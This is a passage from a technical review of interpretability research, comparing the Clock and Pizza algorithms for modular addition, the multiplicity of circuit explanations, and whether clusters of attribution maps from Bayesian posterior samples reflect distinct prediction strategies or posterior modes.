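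Two networks that agree on every input share a prediction strategy, but they can still use different algorithms, meaning different series of internal steps. The best-studied example is modular addition, a task small enough for researchers to check every possible input.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number $p$. On a clock, for example, eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers with $p=59$, which gives 3,481 possible pairs of numbers. They used 80 percent of the pairs for training and kept only the networks that answered all the remaining pairs correctly.

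Each number enters the network as a learned list of values, its embedding. After training, the embeddings often place the numbers around circles, with the number $a$ at $(\cos wa,\sin wa)$, where $w=2\pi k/p$. The whole number $k$, called the frequency, determines their order around the circle. If $k=1$, the numbers are in counting order, as on a clock face. If $k=17$ and $p=59$, neighbours on the circle differ by 7, because $17\times7=119$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59.

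The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in a transformer, adds the two angles:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb .$$

Each candidate answer $c$ then gets the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest for the correct answer. The formulas multiply values from one number by values from the other, which an attention layer can do because it computes attention weights from the tokens and multiplies other values by those weights.

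The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead:

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\;\sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the possible answers divide the disc into slices. The midpoint's direction is half the required angle, sometimes plus half a turn, and the network has to double it. ReLU units can do this approximately, because they can compute absolute values and $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$. The score for $c$ is then roughly

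$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

Take $8+6$ on a 12-hour circle with 30 degrees per hour. The numbers are at 240 and 180 degrees, which are the points $(-0.5,-0.866)$ and $(-1,0)$. The Clock's two formulas give 0.5 and 0.866, the point at 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. The Pizza's midpoint is $(x,y)=(-0.75,-0.433)$, at 210 degrees. Its absolute values give

$$|x|-|y|=0.317,\qquad \frac{|x+y|-|x-y|}{\sqrt2}=0.612,$$

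which is a point at about 63 degrees. The nearest hour is again 2.

The Pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs (8, 2) and (9, 3) both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums modulo 12 are 10 and 0. When $p$ is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still have scores close to zero. Trained networks reduce this problem by combining circles with different frequencies, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on another.

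### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one with every attention weight set to one. One of their two measurements, gradient symmetricity, compares how an output score responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The responses are the same in the Pizza because only the sum of the embeddings matters. They generally differ in the Clock, where the effect of changing one number depends on the other.

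The second measurement, distance irrelevance, shows how strongly the score for the correct answer depends on $a-b$, as it does in the Pizza algorithm. It is the standard deviation of that score among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. A value near zero means that $a-b$ explains most of the variation in the score.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
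|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left in the embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |

The first network fits the Pizza algorithm, and the second fits the Clock. When only one circle was kept in the first network's embeddings, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula.

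The two networks give the same answer to every pair of numbers, but they are not functionally equivalent, because they differ in distance irrelevance, which depends only on output scores. The Pizza network's confidence varies with the distance between the numbers, so the scores contain a clue to the algorithm that is missing from the answers alone.

### What determines which algorithm appears

Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of constant and ordinary attention with a parameter called the attention rate, which runs from 0 (constant) to 1 (ordinary). One-layer transformers with low rates mostly learned the Pizza and those with high rates mostly learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. The transition came at a higher rate in wider networks. The researchers suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than attention, and so favours the Pizza. Consistent with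 this, a very wide network with fully ordinary attention learned the Pizza in one of several runs.

Some networks seem to use the Clock on one circle and the Pizza on another, and many use neither. The embeddings formed clean circles in only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers and in 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. In the rest, they formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out what those networks compute. Modular addition may therefore have many more than two algorithms, if the differences between these networks amount to different algorithms.

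### The case for one shared algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm with different details. Their argument starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 satisfies both.

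A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but McCracken and colleagues found an approximate version of the same idea. The input to almost every first-layer unit is close to one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$, both with the same frequency. That frequency places the numbers around a circle, and the unit is active for numbers near each other on it. With frequency 17, for example, the neighbours of 10 are 3 and 17. One frequency only roughly indicates the answer, so the network combines several to identify it.

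On this account, the number of frequencies should grow only as the logarithm of $p$. The researchers prove a bound for randomly chosen frequencies, which implies that four frequencies for $p=59$ and eight for $p=5{,}900$ are enough to give at least an even chance of separating the correct answer from every other by a tenth of the maximum score. In trained networks of both kinds, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically. For many training settings, the researchers could also replace the units' activity with fitted waves and keep perfect accuracy.

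McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits differ in detail, but compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order and store the list of places to visit differently. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the Clock does not occur naturally. They downloaded a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and examined the first-layer units in groups that shared a frequency. In both networks, the inputs to each group formed a flat disc, the shape expected of a Pizza network. They also trained 703 networks of each of four types, and found that the two transformer types had very similar distributions of first-layer units.

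The evidence for a close resemblance is strong, but the conclusion that the Clock never occurs goes too far. The supporting theorem assumes that each unit's input is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, which excludes the Clock from the start because the Clock needs products of the two. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that some units in the ordinary-attention networks respond partly to $a+b$ directly. When they repeated the measurements of Zhong and colleagues, the results for the two kinds of transformer overlapped, but gradient symmetricity still differed strongly. The networks probably lie between the two pure algorithms, much closer together than one would expect from the names.

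### Two algorithms or two levels of detail

Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as two algorithms depends on how detailed the description is. They are the same if we describe only their answers, but almost any two networks differ if we list every weight. In between, we can describe both as combining rough positions on several circles, or separate them by noting that only the Clock multiplies the coordinates.

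Sun and Toneva (2026) argue in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that a useful comparison of algorithms must first fix a level of detail. They also propose a way to compare two networks without first working out what each one does. They make variants of one network by altering parts that do not affect the task, then check whether the variants' internal activity resembles the original's more than it resembles the second network's. If it does not, the two networks probably share an algorithm. The score runs from 0 (different) to 1 (indistinguishable).

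The method was tested on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The test used six hand-built versions, four that sort the list and two that count, and 100 variants of each. Different sorting versions had an average score of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting versions. Algorithms can therefore form groups within groups, and the number of algorithms depends on how similar two versions must be to be treated as the same one.

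Whether Clock and Pizza count as different strategies can partly depend on the purpose of the comparison. The difference between them is irrelevant for predicting which answer a network gives to a valid input, but it matters for predicting the effect of internal damage. Keeping only three circles leaves one network with perfect accuracy but makes the other wrong on about 9 percent of pairs.

Even networks with the same algorithm can differ in this way. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31 with a range of training methods. Every method that led to general solutions produced the same circular computation, which their tests distinguished from the Pizza. But the number of units that carried it varied greatly. To estimate this number, they used the sizes $a_j$ of the units' outgoing weights:

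$$\text{effective number of units}=\frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

Networks trained the standard way used about 154 of their 256 first-layer units. Rescaling the gradients so that every unit received a gradient of the same size raised this to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent. Networks that spread the computation over more units were less sensitive to losing individual units. When the networks were later trained on subtraction, those that had concentrated the computation in fewer units learned it about twice as fast, largely by using units that had been idle.

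### Many explanations of one network

Comparing algorithms is harder still if a single network has several valid explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to test the possible explanations exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

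They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the units and connections that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activity. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

Other researchers start from a candidate algorithm and look for units that carry its intermediate results. XOR, for instance, can be computed as "either input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To test a match, they replace the activity of the chosen units with the activity those units have on another input, then check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on the same network. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them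 to the units.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. The 910,000 figure is an underestimate, because the count included only circuits that left out at least 30 percent of the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one.

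*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of why this happens. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The output stays correct if either unit is removed, so a circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both reproduce it. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help to choose between them, because they are the same size. Changing one unit at a time does help. If the input is 0, setting either A or B to 1 changes the output to 1, and only a circuit that includes both units predicts both results.

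These findings make it risky to count algorithms by explaining each network separately. Suppose one researcher finds the first XOR algorithm in network 1 and another finds the second in network 2. Both algorithms might pass the same tests in both networks, so the two explanations are not evidence that the networks differ. To show a difference, the researchers would have to test both algorithms on both networks and find an intervention to which the networks respond differently. Explanations need to be unique for counting algorithms, though Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour.

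Research on larger models has had mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that changing the input examples led to different circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but that these circuits were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied choices in the analysis, found circuits that were not interchangeable and gave conflicting explanations.

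One way around the problem is to measure a property that has a definite value even when several circuits are valid. He and colleagues measured the size of the smallest set of units that carries the information needed for the task. They trained 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to track whether the number of 1s seen so far was odd or even. All reached perfect accuracy, but the smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks therefore differ internally, though the difference depends on the success rate required of the set. The measure shows how many units carry the information but doesn't identify the algorithm.

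### Mechanisms and posterior probability

The networks in these studies are all endpoints of training runs, so they show that distinct mechanisms are possible but not how much posterior probability each one has. Most of the Clocks and Pizzas that Zhong and colleagues compared belong to different posteriors, because changing the attention rate or the width changes the model.

However, a single posterior can contain both kinds of solution. An ordinary transformer has constant attention when its query and key matrices are zero, so its weight space includes Pizza networks as well as Clock networks. Each kind's share of the posterior depends on the evidence for its region of weight space. *Programs as Singularities* shows that, for simple abstract computers, a program's internal structure affects its learning coefficient, which is a reason to expect the shares to differ. Clock and Pizza networks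 may also differ slightly in how well they fit the data, since Pizza networks make less confident predictions for nearly opposite numbers.

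## Grouping the explanations of posterior samples

Working out the internal algorithm of every posterior sample of an image classifier is rarely practical. An easier approach is to compute an attribution map for each sample and sort the maps into groups. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues introduced this method in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) and interpreted the groups as prediction strategies that reflect the modes of the posterior. The maps vary, often strikingly, but similar groups appear when every sample is drawn from the region around one trained network, so the groups are not evidence of several modes.

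### One image, many attribution maps

An attribution map depends on the network's weights, so a distribution over weights produces a distribution over maps. To sample from it, one draws weight settings $\theta^{(1)},\dots,\theta^{(S)}$ from an approximate posterior and computes a map of the same input $x$ with each:

$$R^{(s)}=R_{\theta^{(s)}}(x),\qquad s=1,\dots,S .$$

The method works with any attribution technique. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class changes when a pixel changes slightly. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral reference image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's result by the difference between the two images. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels, keeping the total constant.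 Bykov and colleagues found that 100 samples were enough for a stable result, which takes about 100 times as much computation as a single attribution map.

### What the mean map hides

The obvious way to summarize the maps is to average them. Bykov and colleagues prove that, for gradients, integrated gradients and the basic form of LRP, the mean map equals the map of the averaged output, except at a negligible set of inputs. These techniques are linear, so averaging the outputs also averages their slopes. The equality generally fails for nonlinear techniques such as LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input.

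The mean map hides disagreement between the samples, even when it correctly explains the average. Bykov and colleagues therefore proposed two more maps, which use percentiles of each pixel's relevance across the samples. The Intersection map uses the 5th percentile, so a pixel has a high value only if about 95 percent of the samples give it high relevance. The Union map uses the 95th percentile, so a pixel can have a high value even if only a small minority of the samples give it high relevance.

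In the following example, an image has two halves, and each network gives each half a relevance between 0 and 1.

| How the networks use the two halves | Mean | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use both halves moderately | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Half use only the left, half only the right | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Half use both strongly, half use neither | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

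The mean is the same in all three cases. The percentile maps distinguish the first case from the others, but they can't distinguish the second from the third because they are computed separately for each pixel. In the second case the two halves are alternatives, and in the third they occur together. Distinguishing these two cases requires comparing whole maps, which is the main reason for grouping the maps.

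A summary can also describe a combination that no network uses, like the Union map in the second row. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, found a real case with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. Bensmail fitted 10,000 models, one for each combination of 100 data splits and 100 strengths of the penalty on large weights. The most strongly and most weakly penalised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highest.

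Bensmail then simulated 50 researchers who each averaged the explanations over a range of penalties and reported the top 50 genes. For 43 of them, the list combined the genes of the two kinds of model more fully than any single model they had fitted. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes of the strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 splits, but in none of the 50 reported lists.

### How well the percentile maps find an object

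Bykov and colleagues tested the summaries on handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs, where only the digit determines the label. They drew 100 samples from each of a deep ensemble, a Laplace approximation and MC dropout, and applied LRP to 10,000 test images. The ranking score in the table is the probability that a random digit pixel has higher relevance than a random background pixel, so 0.5 is chance. The other measure is the share of positive relevance that lies on the digit.

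| Map | Ranking score, ensemble | Share on digit, ensemble | Ranking score, dropout | Share on digit, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 94% | 0.51 | 91% |
| Intersection | 0.16 | 100% | 0.17 | 99% |
| Union | 0.88 | 77% | 0.86 | 87% |

They conclude that the Union map covers the object better, while the Intersection map marks few pixels, nearly all of them correct. With the Laplace approximation, however, the Intersection map was less precise than the mean map, with 78 percent of its positive relevance on the digit compared with 85 percent.

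The ranking scores may have another explanation. The mean map scores at chance, and the other two score about equally far above and below chance. We would expect this if relevance varied more across networks on the digit than on the background, because a wider spread raises the 95th percentile and lowers the 5th. The Union map may therefore score well because it marks where the networks disagree.

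They also retrained VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2007, the collection with the watermarked horse pictures. The watermark was prominent in the Intersection map for "horse", meaning that at least 95 percent of the samples gave it high relevance. If these networks do rely on the watermark, they share a strategy, but the maps are the only evidence that they do. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the watermark out of such a picture, the output of their own deep network barely changed, so the retrained network needs the same test.

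### From maps to groups

For the grouping, Bykov and colleagues used SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which Lapuschkin and colleagues had developed to compare one network's maps of many images. Bykov and colleagues instead applied it to many networks' maps of one image. The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw the posterior samples and compute an attribution map for each.
2. Rescale each map so that positive values run from 0 to 1 and negative ones from −1 to 0. Then shrink it by averaging blocks of neighbouring pixels, which makes small shifts matter less.
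3. Build a graph with one point per map. Connect two maps if either is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other, and record the connections in a matrix $M$ of ones and zeros.
4. Compute the graph's Laplacian matrix, $L=D-M$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ contains each map's number of connections, and find its eigenvalues.
5. Sort the eigenvalues and look for the first large jump, called the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues below it is the number of groups. Assign the maps to groups with k-means, an algorithm that places each point with the nearest of several centres, using the eigenvectors as coordinates.
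6. Average the maps in each group. Bykov and colleagues treat each average as a main strategy for that image, and the group's share of the maps as the strategy's strength.

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of disconnected pieces of the graph. Suppose six maps form two groups of three, and $k=2$. If each map's nearest neighbours are the other two in its group, the graph is two separate triangles with eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The two zeros indicate two groups. If one map is also connected to a map in the other group, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The graph is now in one piece, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 still indicates two groups.

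The eigenvalues for real maps may not show such a clear gap. If the maps vary smoothly, the eigenvalues rise gradually, and the choice of how many groups to use is partly arbitrary. Rescaling can also exaggerate differences, because it stretches a faint, noisy map to the same range as a strong one. A null test is needed to show whether the groups are more distinct than chance would produce.

### Seven groups for one pair of trousers

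The central example uses LeNet, a small image classifier, trained on Fashion-MNIST with dropout. Bykov and colleagues took one picture of a pair of trousers and computed a gradient map for each dropout sample. They used SpRAy to divide the maps into seven groups with visibly different averages. They interpret each group as a decision-making pattern, and the group's size as a measure of how important that pattern is to the prediction.

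All seven groups came from one trained network. Dropout can still change a network greatly, especially here, where three layers of the network each had a dropout rate of one half. On average, only a quarter of the units in such a layer are switched on in both of two random samples. Many programs also scale up the remaining units to compensate. At dropout rate $q$, the typical change in the affected weights, relative to their original size, is then

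$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}} ,$$

which is 0.23 for a rate of 5 percent and 1 for a rate of one half. Samples from a single solution can therefore be very different networks.

The dropout method itself might have created the groups. In the convolutional layers, it switched off whole feature maps, the grids of units that each detect one pattern across the image. LeNet usually has six feature maps in its first layer, which allows only 64 on-off combinations, so the seven groups could partly reflect which of the six were on. A group's size also doesn't estimate posterior probability, because it is only the share of random dropout patterns that gave similar explanations.

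The example also doesn't establish whether the groups are different decision strategies. It covers only one image, and nobody changed the trousers in that image to test whether networks in different groups responded differently.

### The claim in 2021 and in 2025

In the abstract of the 2021 preprint, Bykov and colleagues state that Bayesian neural networks implicitly use several different prediction strategies. They attribute this to the networks' many modes, and write that "approximately one can think of a mode as a prototypical prediction strategy". They present the grouping as a way to make the modes visible.

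In a revised version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2025) describe the groups as an exploratory view of how explanations vary and state that they do not assume the groups correspond to posterior modes. In the limitations, they note that the results depend on the chosen approximation and that they do not claim to recover the true modes of the posterior. The new abstract no longer mentions multiple strategies as a finding.

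However, the introduction still contains the sentence about prototypical strategies and the statement that the method visualises the modes. The caption of the trousers figure still equates each mode with a decision-making pattern. These passages are hard to reconcile with the new caveats, and a reader who sees only the introduction could miss them. The caveats fit the experiment better, because dropout around one trained network cannot show how many separate modes the posterior has.

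### Pictures of what a class looks like to a network

An attribution map explains one answer to one image. Grinwald and colleagues instead used feature visualisation, which produces a picture of what a network responds to in general. It starts with a random image $v$ and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the activation $a(v)$ of a chosen unit:

$$\hat v=\arg\max_v\,\big[a(v)+R(v)\big].$$

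The term $R(v)$ favours natural-looking images, because otherwise the result tends to be fine-grained noise. Random rotations, shifts and rescaling between steps serve the same purpose. For a network trained to recognise scenes, maximising the score for "farm" produces a picture with fragments of red barns, tractors, animals, fields and fences.

Two such pictures can show the same objects in different places, so comparing them pixel by pixel would be misleading. Grinwald and colleagues instead trained a second network to convert each picture into a short list of numbers. They trained it to give similar numbers to randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured versions of one picture and different numbers to different pictures. To check this method, they made five pictures from different random starts for each of 100 sampled networks. The lists for pictures from the same network were much closer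 together than those for pictures from different networks, so the random starts mattered little.

They then tested whether varied pictures go with uncertain predictions. They assembled 100 sets of 100 networks and measured the variance of each set's pictures. They compared this with the average entropy of the set's predictions,

$$H(x)=-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x),$$

where $p(c\mid x)$ is the average probability that the set gives to class $c$. The correlation was 0.83, so the variance of the pictures accounted for about 69 percent of the variation in entropy between sets.

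This is good evidence that the pictures reflect something about the predictions. It is weaker evidence that they show disagreement between the networks, because this entropy depends only on the average prediction, which can be uncertain even when the networks agree.

### Ten modes and the groups they form

Grinwald and colleagues compared several posterior approximations, including MultiSWAG with ten separately trained components, for ResNet-50 on Places365, a collection of about 1.4 million training photographs in 365 types of scene. They drew 100 networks from each approximation, made a "farm" picture for each network, and grouped the pictures with k-means, choosing the number of groups by eye.

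The MultiSWAG pictures formed about ten groups, and most networks from the same component were in the same group. This is the closest match between modes and groups in this line of work. It shows that separately trained networks produce recognisably different pictures, but not that they use different strategies. Tractors were more common in one group, animals in another and red barns in a third. The other seven groups had similar content, each with the full range of farm features.

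MC dropout produced five to seven groups, which specialised more clearly at a dropout rate of 5 percent. One group mainly had barns, another tractors and a third animals. The table ranks the approximations by the variance of their pictures.

| Approximation | Trained solutions | Variety of pictures | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 | lowest | 54.8% |
| MultiSWAG | 10 | second lowest | 56.6% |
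| MC dropout, 5% | 1 | third | 55.7% |
| MC dropout, 10% | 1 | second highest | 55.1% |
| MC dropout, 25% | 1 | highest | 51.7% |

MC dropout around one solution therefore gave more varied features than an approximation with ten modes. If varied explanations were a sign of several modes, the ten-mode approximation would have given the more varied features. At a dropout rate of 25 percent, some of the variety probably reflects damage to the network, since accuracy fell, the pictures became less clear, and some groups differed in their colours. Damage is a less likely explanation at 5 percent, where accuracy was close to that of MultiSWAG.

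Grinwald and colleagues trained a separate measuring network for each approximation, so the variances used for the ranking may not be on exactly the same scale. The ranking does, however, agree with their visual comparison of the pictures. Even without the ranking, the specialised dropout groups show that one trained solution can produce distinct kinds of explanation.

### The pasted sheep

Grinwald and colleagues also changed some images to test what the pictures seemed to show. They drew ten networks from MC dropout with a dropout rate of 5 percent and gave them a photograph of a farm without animals. Four networks classified it as "farm", and the other six as "barn" or "vegetable garden". The pictures for "farm" from those six networks mostly contained animals or fur, while those from the other four did not, which suggested that the six relied on animals to recognize a farm.

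The researchers cut a small sheep out of another photograph and pasted it into the first. All ten networks then classified the image as "farm". In a second example, pasting a horse had the same effect on networks whose pictures contained animals. In a third, pasting a red barn corrected the predictions of networks whose pictures contained barns.

These edits show that the pasted object affects the answer, but not that the two groups use different rules. The four networks were already right, so their answers could not show whether they also respond to sheep. Suppose all ten networks add up evidence from fields, fences and animals in the same way, but six need slightly more evidence before they answer "farm". The sheep would then correct those six networks' answers and leave the other four unchanged, as observed.

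A stronger test would measure how much each object raises the "farm" score in every network. If a sheep raised it more in the first group and a barn raised it more in the second, different thresholds could not explain the result. The test would also need many images, since Grinwald and colleagues chose their images because the networks disagreed about them. Even a clear difference between the groups would not be a difference between modes, because the groups consist of dropout samples of one trained network.

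### Variety within and between modes

The same researchers used MultiSWAG to study how the modes change with the width of a network. They trained versions of WideResNet-28, an image classifier with 28 layers, on CIFAR-100, with between 0.2 and 10 times the usual number of channels. For each width, they fitted ten components and drew 100 networks from each, then made pictures of the class "castle". Let $z_{k,t}$ be the numerical description of the picture from network $t$ of component $k$, $\mu_k$ the description for the component's centre, and $\bar\mu$ the average of the ten centres. They measured

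$$\text{variety between modes}=\frac1{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\lVert\mu_k-\bar\mu\rVert^2,$$

$$\text{variety within modes}=\frac1{1000}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\sum_{t=1}^{100}\lVert z_{k,t}-\mu_k\rVert^2 .$$

As networks got wider, variety fell between modes and rose within them. The ten components formed separate clusters in narrow networks but overlapped in the widest ones. Grinwald and colleagues found the same trend on two other image collections and with two other measuring networks. The trend is consistent with the sampling results of Kobialka and colleagues, whose chains overlapped more in wider networks.

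The narrowest network had 5,008 weights and an accuracy of 28 percent, and the pictures from its modes differed mostly in colours and simple patterns. The wide separation in this network may therefore have little to do with decision strategies. At the usual width, the pictures contained recognisable towers, but their colour schemes still differed between modes. In the widest network, with 36.5 million weights and an accuracy of 83 percent, the pictures from different modes were very similar.

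Modes whose explanations look similar can still make different predictions. Combining the ten components improved accuracy most at the usual width and less in wider networks, which fits the idea that the modes became more alike. But it improved the calibration of the predicted probabilities most in the wide networks, so those modes must still have computed somewhat different functions.

### Five groups from a single Gaussian

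Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) give the most direct example of explanations that form groups even though the approximate posterior has only one mode. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, they trained a network to identify disturbances in mains voltage, such as short dips and bursts of oscillation. They then fitted a Laplace approximation, which always has a single mode.

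They used occlusion maps, which show how much the probability of the correct class falls when each 20-millisecond cycle of the signal is set to zero in turn. For one signal with a brief oscillation, they computed maps for 500 sampled networks, all of which classified it correctly. Following Bykov and colleagues, they grouped the maps with k-means and obtained five groups. In the tightest group, relevance was concentrated on the real disturbance, and across the other groups it shifted gradually away from it.

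K-means returns as many groups as the user requests, and the gradual shift suggests that it divided a continuous range into five parts. But even clearly separate groups would not imply separate modes, because a network can produce two distinct kinds of relevance map from weights in a single mode. For example, if a weight $w$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the relevance of a pixel is $\tanh(10w)$, then the weight has one mode, but about 88 percent of the relevance values are within 0.1 of −1 or 1.

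Conversely, any number of modes can form a single group, because functionally equivalent copies of a mode have the same gradient map. The number of groups is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of modes.

Occlusion maps are still closer to evidence about strategies than gradient maps, because they record how the output responds to a specific change in the input. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi show maps for three sampled networks that all correctly identified a signal with both a flicker and a dip. One map emphasised the flicker, another the dip, and the third both. If such differences hold for many signals, they could be differences in strategy within a single mode.

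Bensmail's results also show that explanations can vary without multiple modes. The loss for logistic regression with a given penalty on squared weights has only one minimum, so the posterior has one mode. The explanations changed gradually as the penalty, and therefore the prior, changed. Bensmail therefore avoids describing the two ends of this range as separate clusters.

Bensmail also trained deep networks with different random seeds on the same data. Most had similar attributions for the score of one class, but in a minority the attributions had the opposite sign. The minority may still have made predictions in the same way as the rest, because class probabilities usually depend only on the differences between class scores. For an input $x$, the scores $(x,-x)$ and $(-x,-3x)$ both differ by $2x$ and give the same probabilities, but the gradient of the first score is 1 in one case and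 −1 in the other.

### What more samples can and cannot fix

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, developed a general theory of such distributions of explanations. They separate the error from using a limited number of samples from the error in the approximate posterior. For a feature whose relevance is between 0 and 1, the result implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

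$$\left|\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}R_i^{(s)}-\mathbb E_P[R_i]\right|\le W_1(P,Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2S}} .$$

Here $R_i$ is the relevance of feature $i$, $P$ is the distribution of maps under the exact posterior, and $Q$ is the distribution under the approximation. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the minimum average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. With $\delta=0.05$, the last term falls from 0.14 for 100 samples to 0.014 for 10,000, while the first term stays the same.

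Suppose the exact posterior has 70 percent of its probability in a mode where a watermark has relevance 0, and 30 percent in a mode where it has relevance 1. The correct average relevance is 0.3. An approximation around the first mode, such as dropout, would give 0 however many samples one draws, because more samples only describe the variation around that mode more precisely.

The percentile maps have the same limitation. When 100 sampled relevance values are sorted, the next sampled value falls between the 5th and the 95th with probability at least 90/101, or about 89 percent. Chen, Yu and colleagues point out that this holds for new samples from the same approximation, not for samples from the exact posterior.

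How much the explanations vary can also depend on a tuning constant. In the researchers' own electrical experiments, the Laplace approximation initially spread the weights too widely, so they multiplied the estimated curvature by $1.75\times10^{10}$ to give the predictions the right level of confidence. Where the curvature term dominates, this divides a weight's standard deviation by about 130,000. After adjustments this large, the variety of the maps is hardly a direct measurement of the posterior.

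They also compared mean occlusion maps with the known locations of the disturbances. Overlap is the area that the map and the disturbance share, divided by their combined area. The table covers the seven types of disturbance that do not fill most of the signal.

| Source of the mean map | Overlap with the disturbance | Share of relevance inside it |
|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 0.257 | 0.173 |
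| Deep ensemble of five | 0.299 | 0.147 |
| Laplace, 20 samples | 0.257 | 0.165 |
| MC dropout, 20 samples | 0.252 | 0.184 |

Of the three, the ensemble differed most from the single network, with better overlap but a smaller share of relevance in the right place. Samples scattered around one solution can vary widely while their average stays near that solution, but separately trained networks can shift the average, which a measure of variety alone would not detect.

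Some variation comes from the explanation technique and not from the networks. LIME uses random alterations of the input, so it can give two different maps for the same network. For a feature's relevance $R$, Chen, Yu and colleagues divide the total variance into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb E[R\mid\theta]\big)+\mathbb E_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid\theta)\big].$$

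LIME maps can vary between networks and between repeated explanations of the same network. Measuring these separately requires several maps per network. Chen, Yu and colleagues computed only one for each, so their LIME results combine both kinds of variation. Grinwald and colleagues produced five pictures for each network, which made their comparison more informative.

Two techniques can also give different explanations of the same model. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), the average prediction of 60 pruned versions of image networks matched human ratings of authenticity better than any single model did. LIME maps of this ensemble correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6 with maps from another technique. Explanations were more consistent for images that people judged more authentic. The number of groups found for one image, such as the pair of trousers,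 may therefore not apply to other images or explanation techniques.

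## Tests to run before calling a group of networks a strategy

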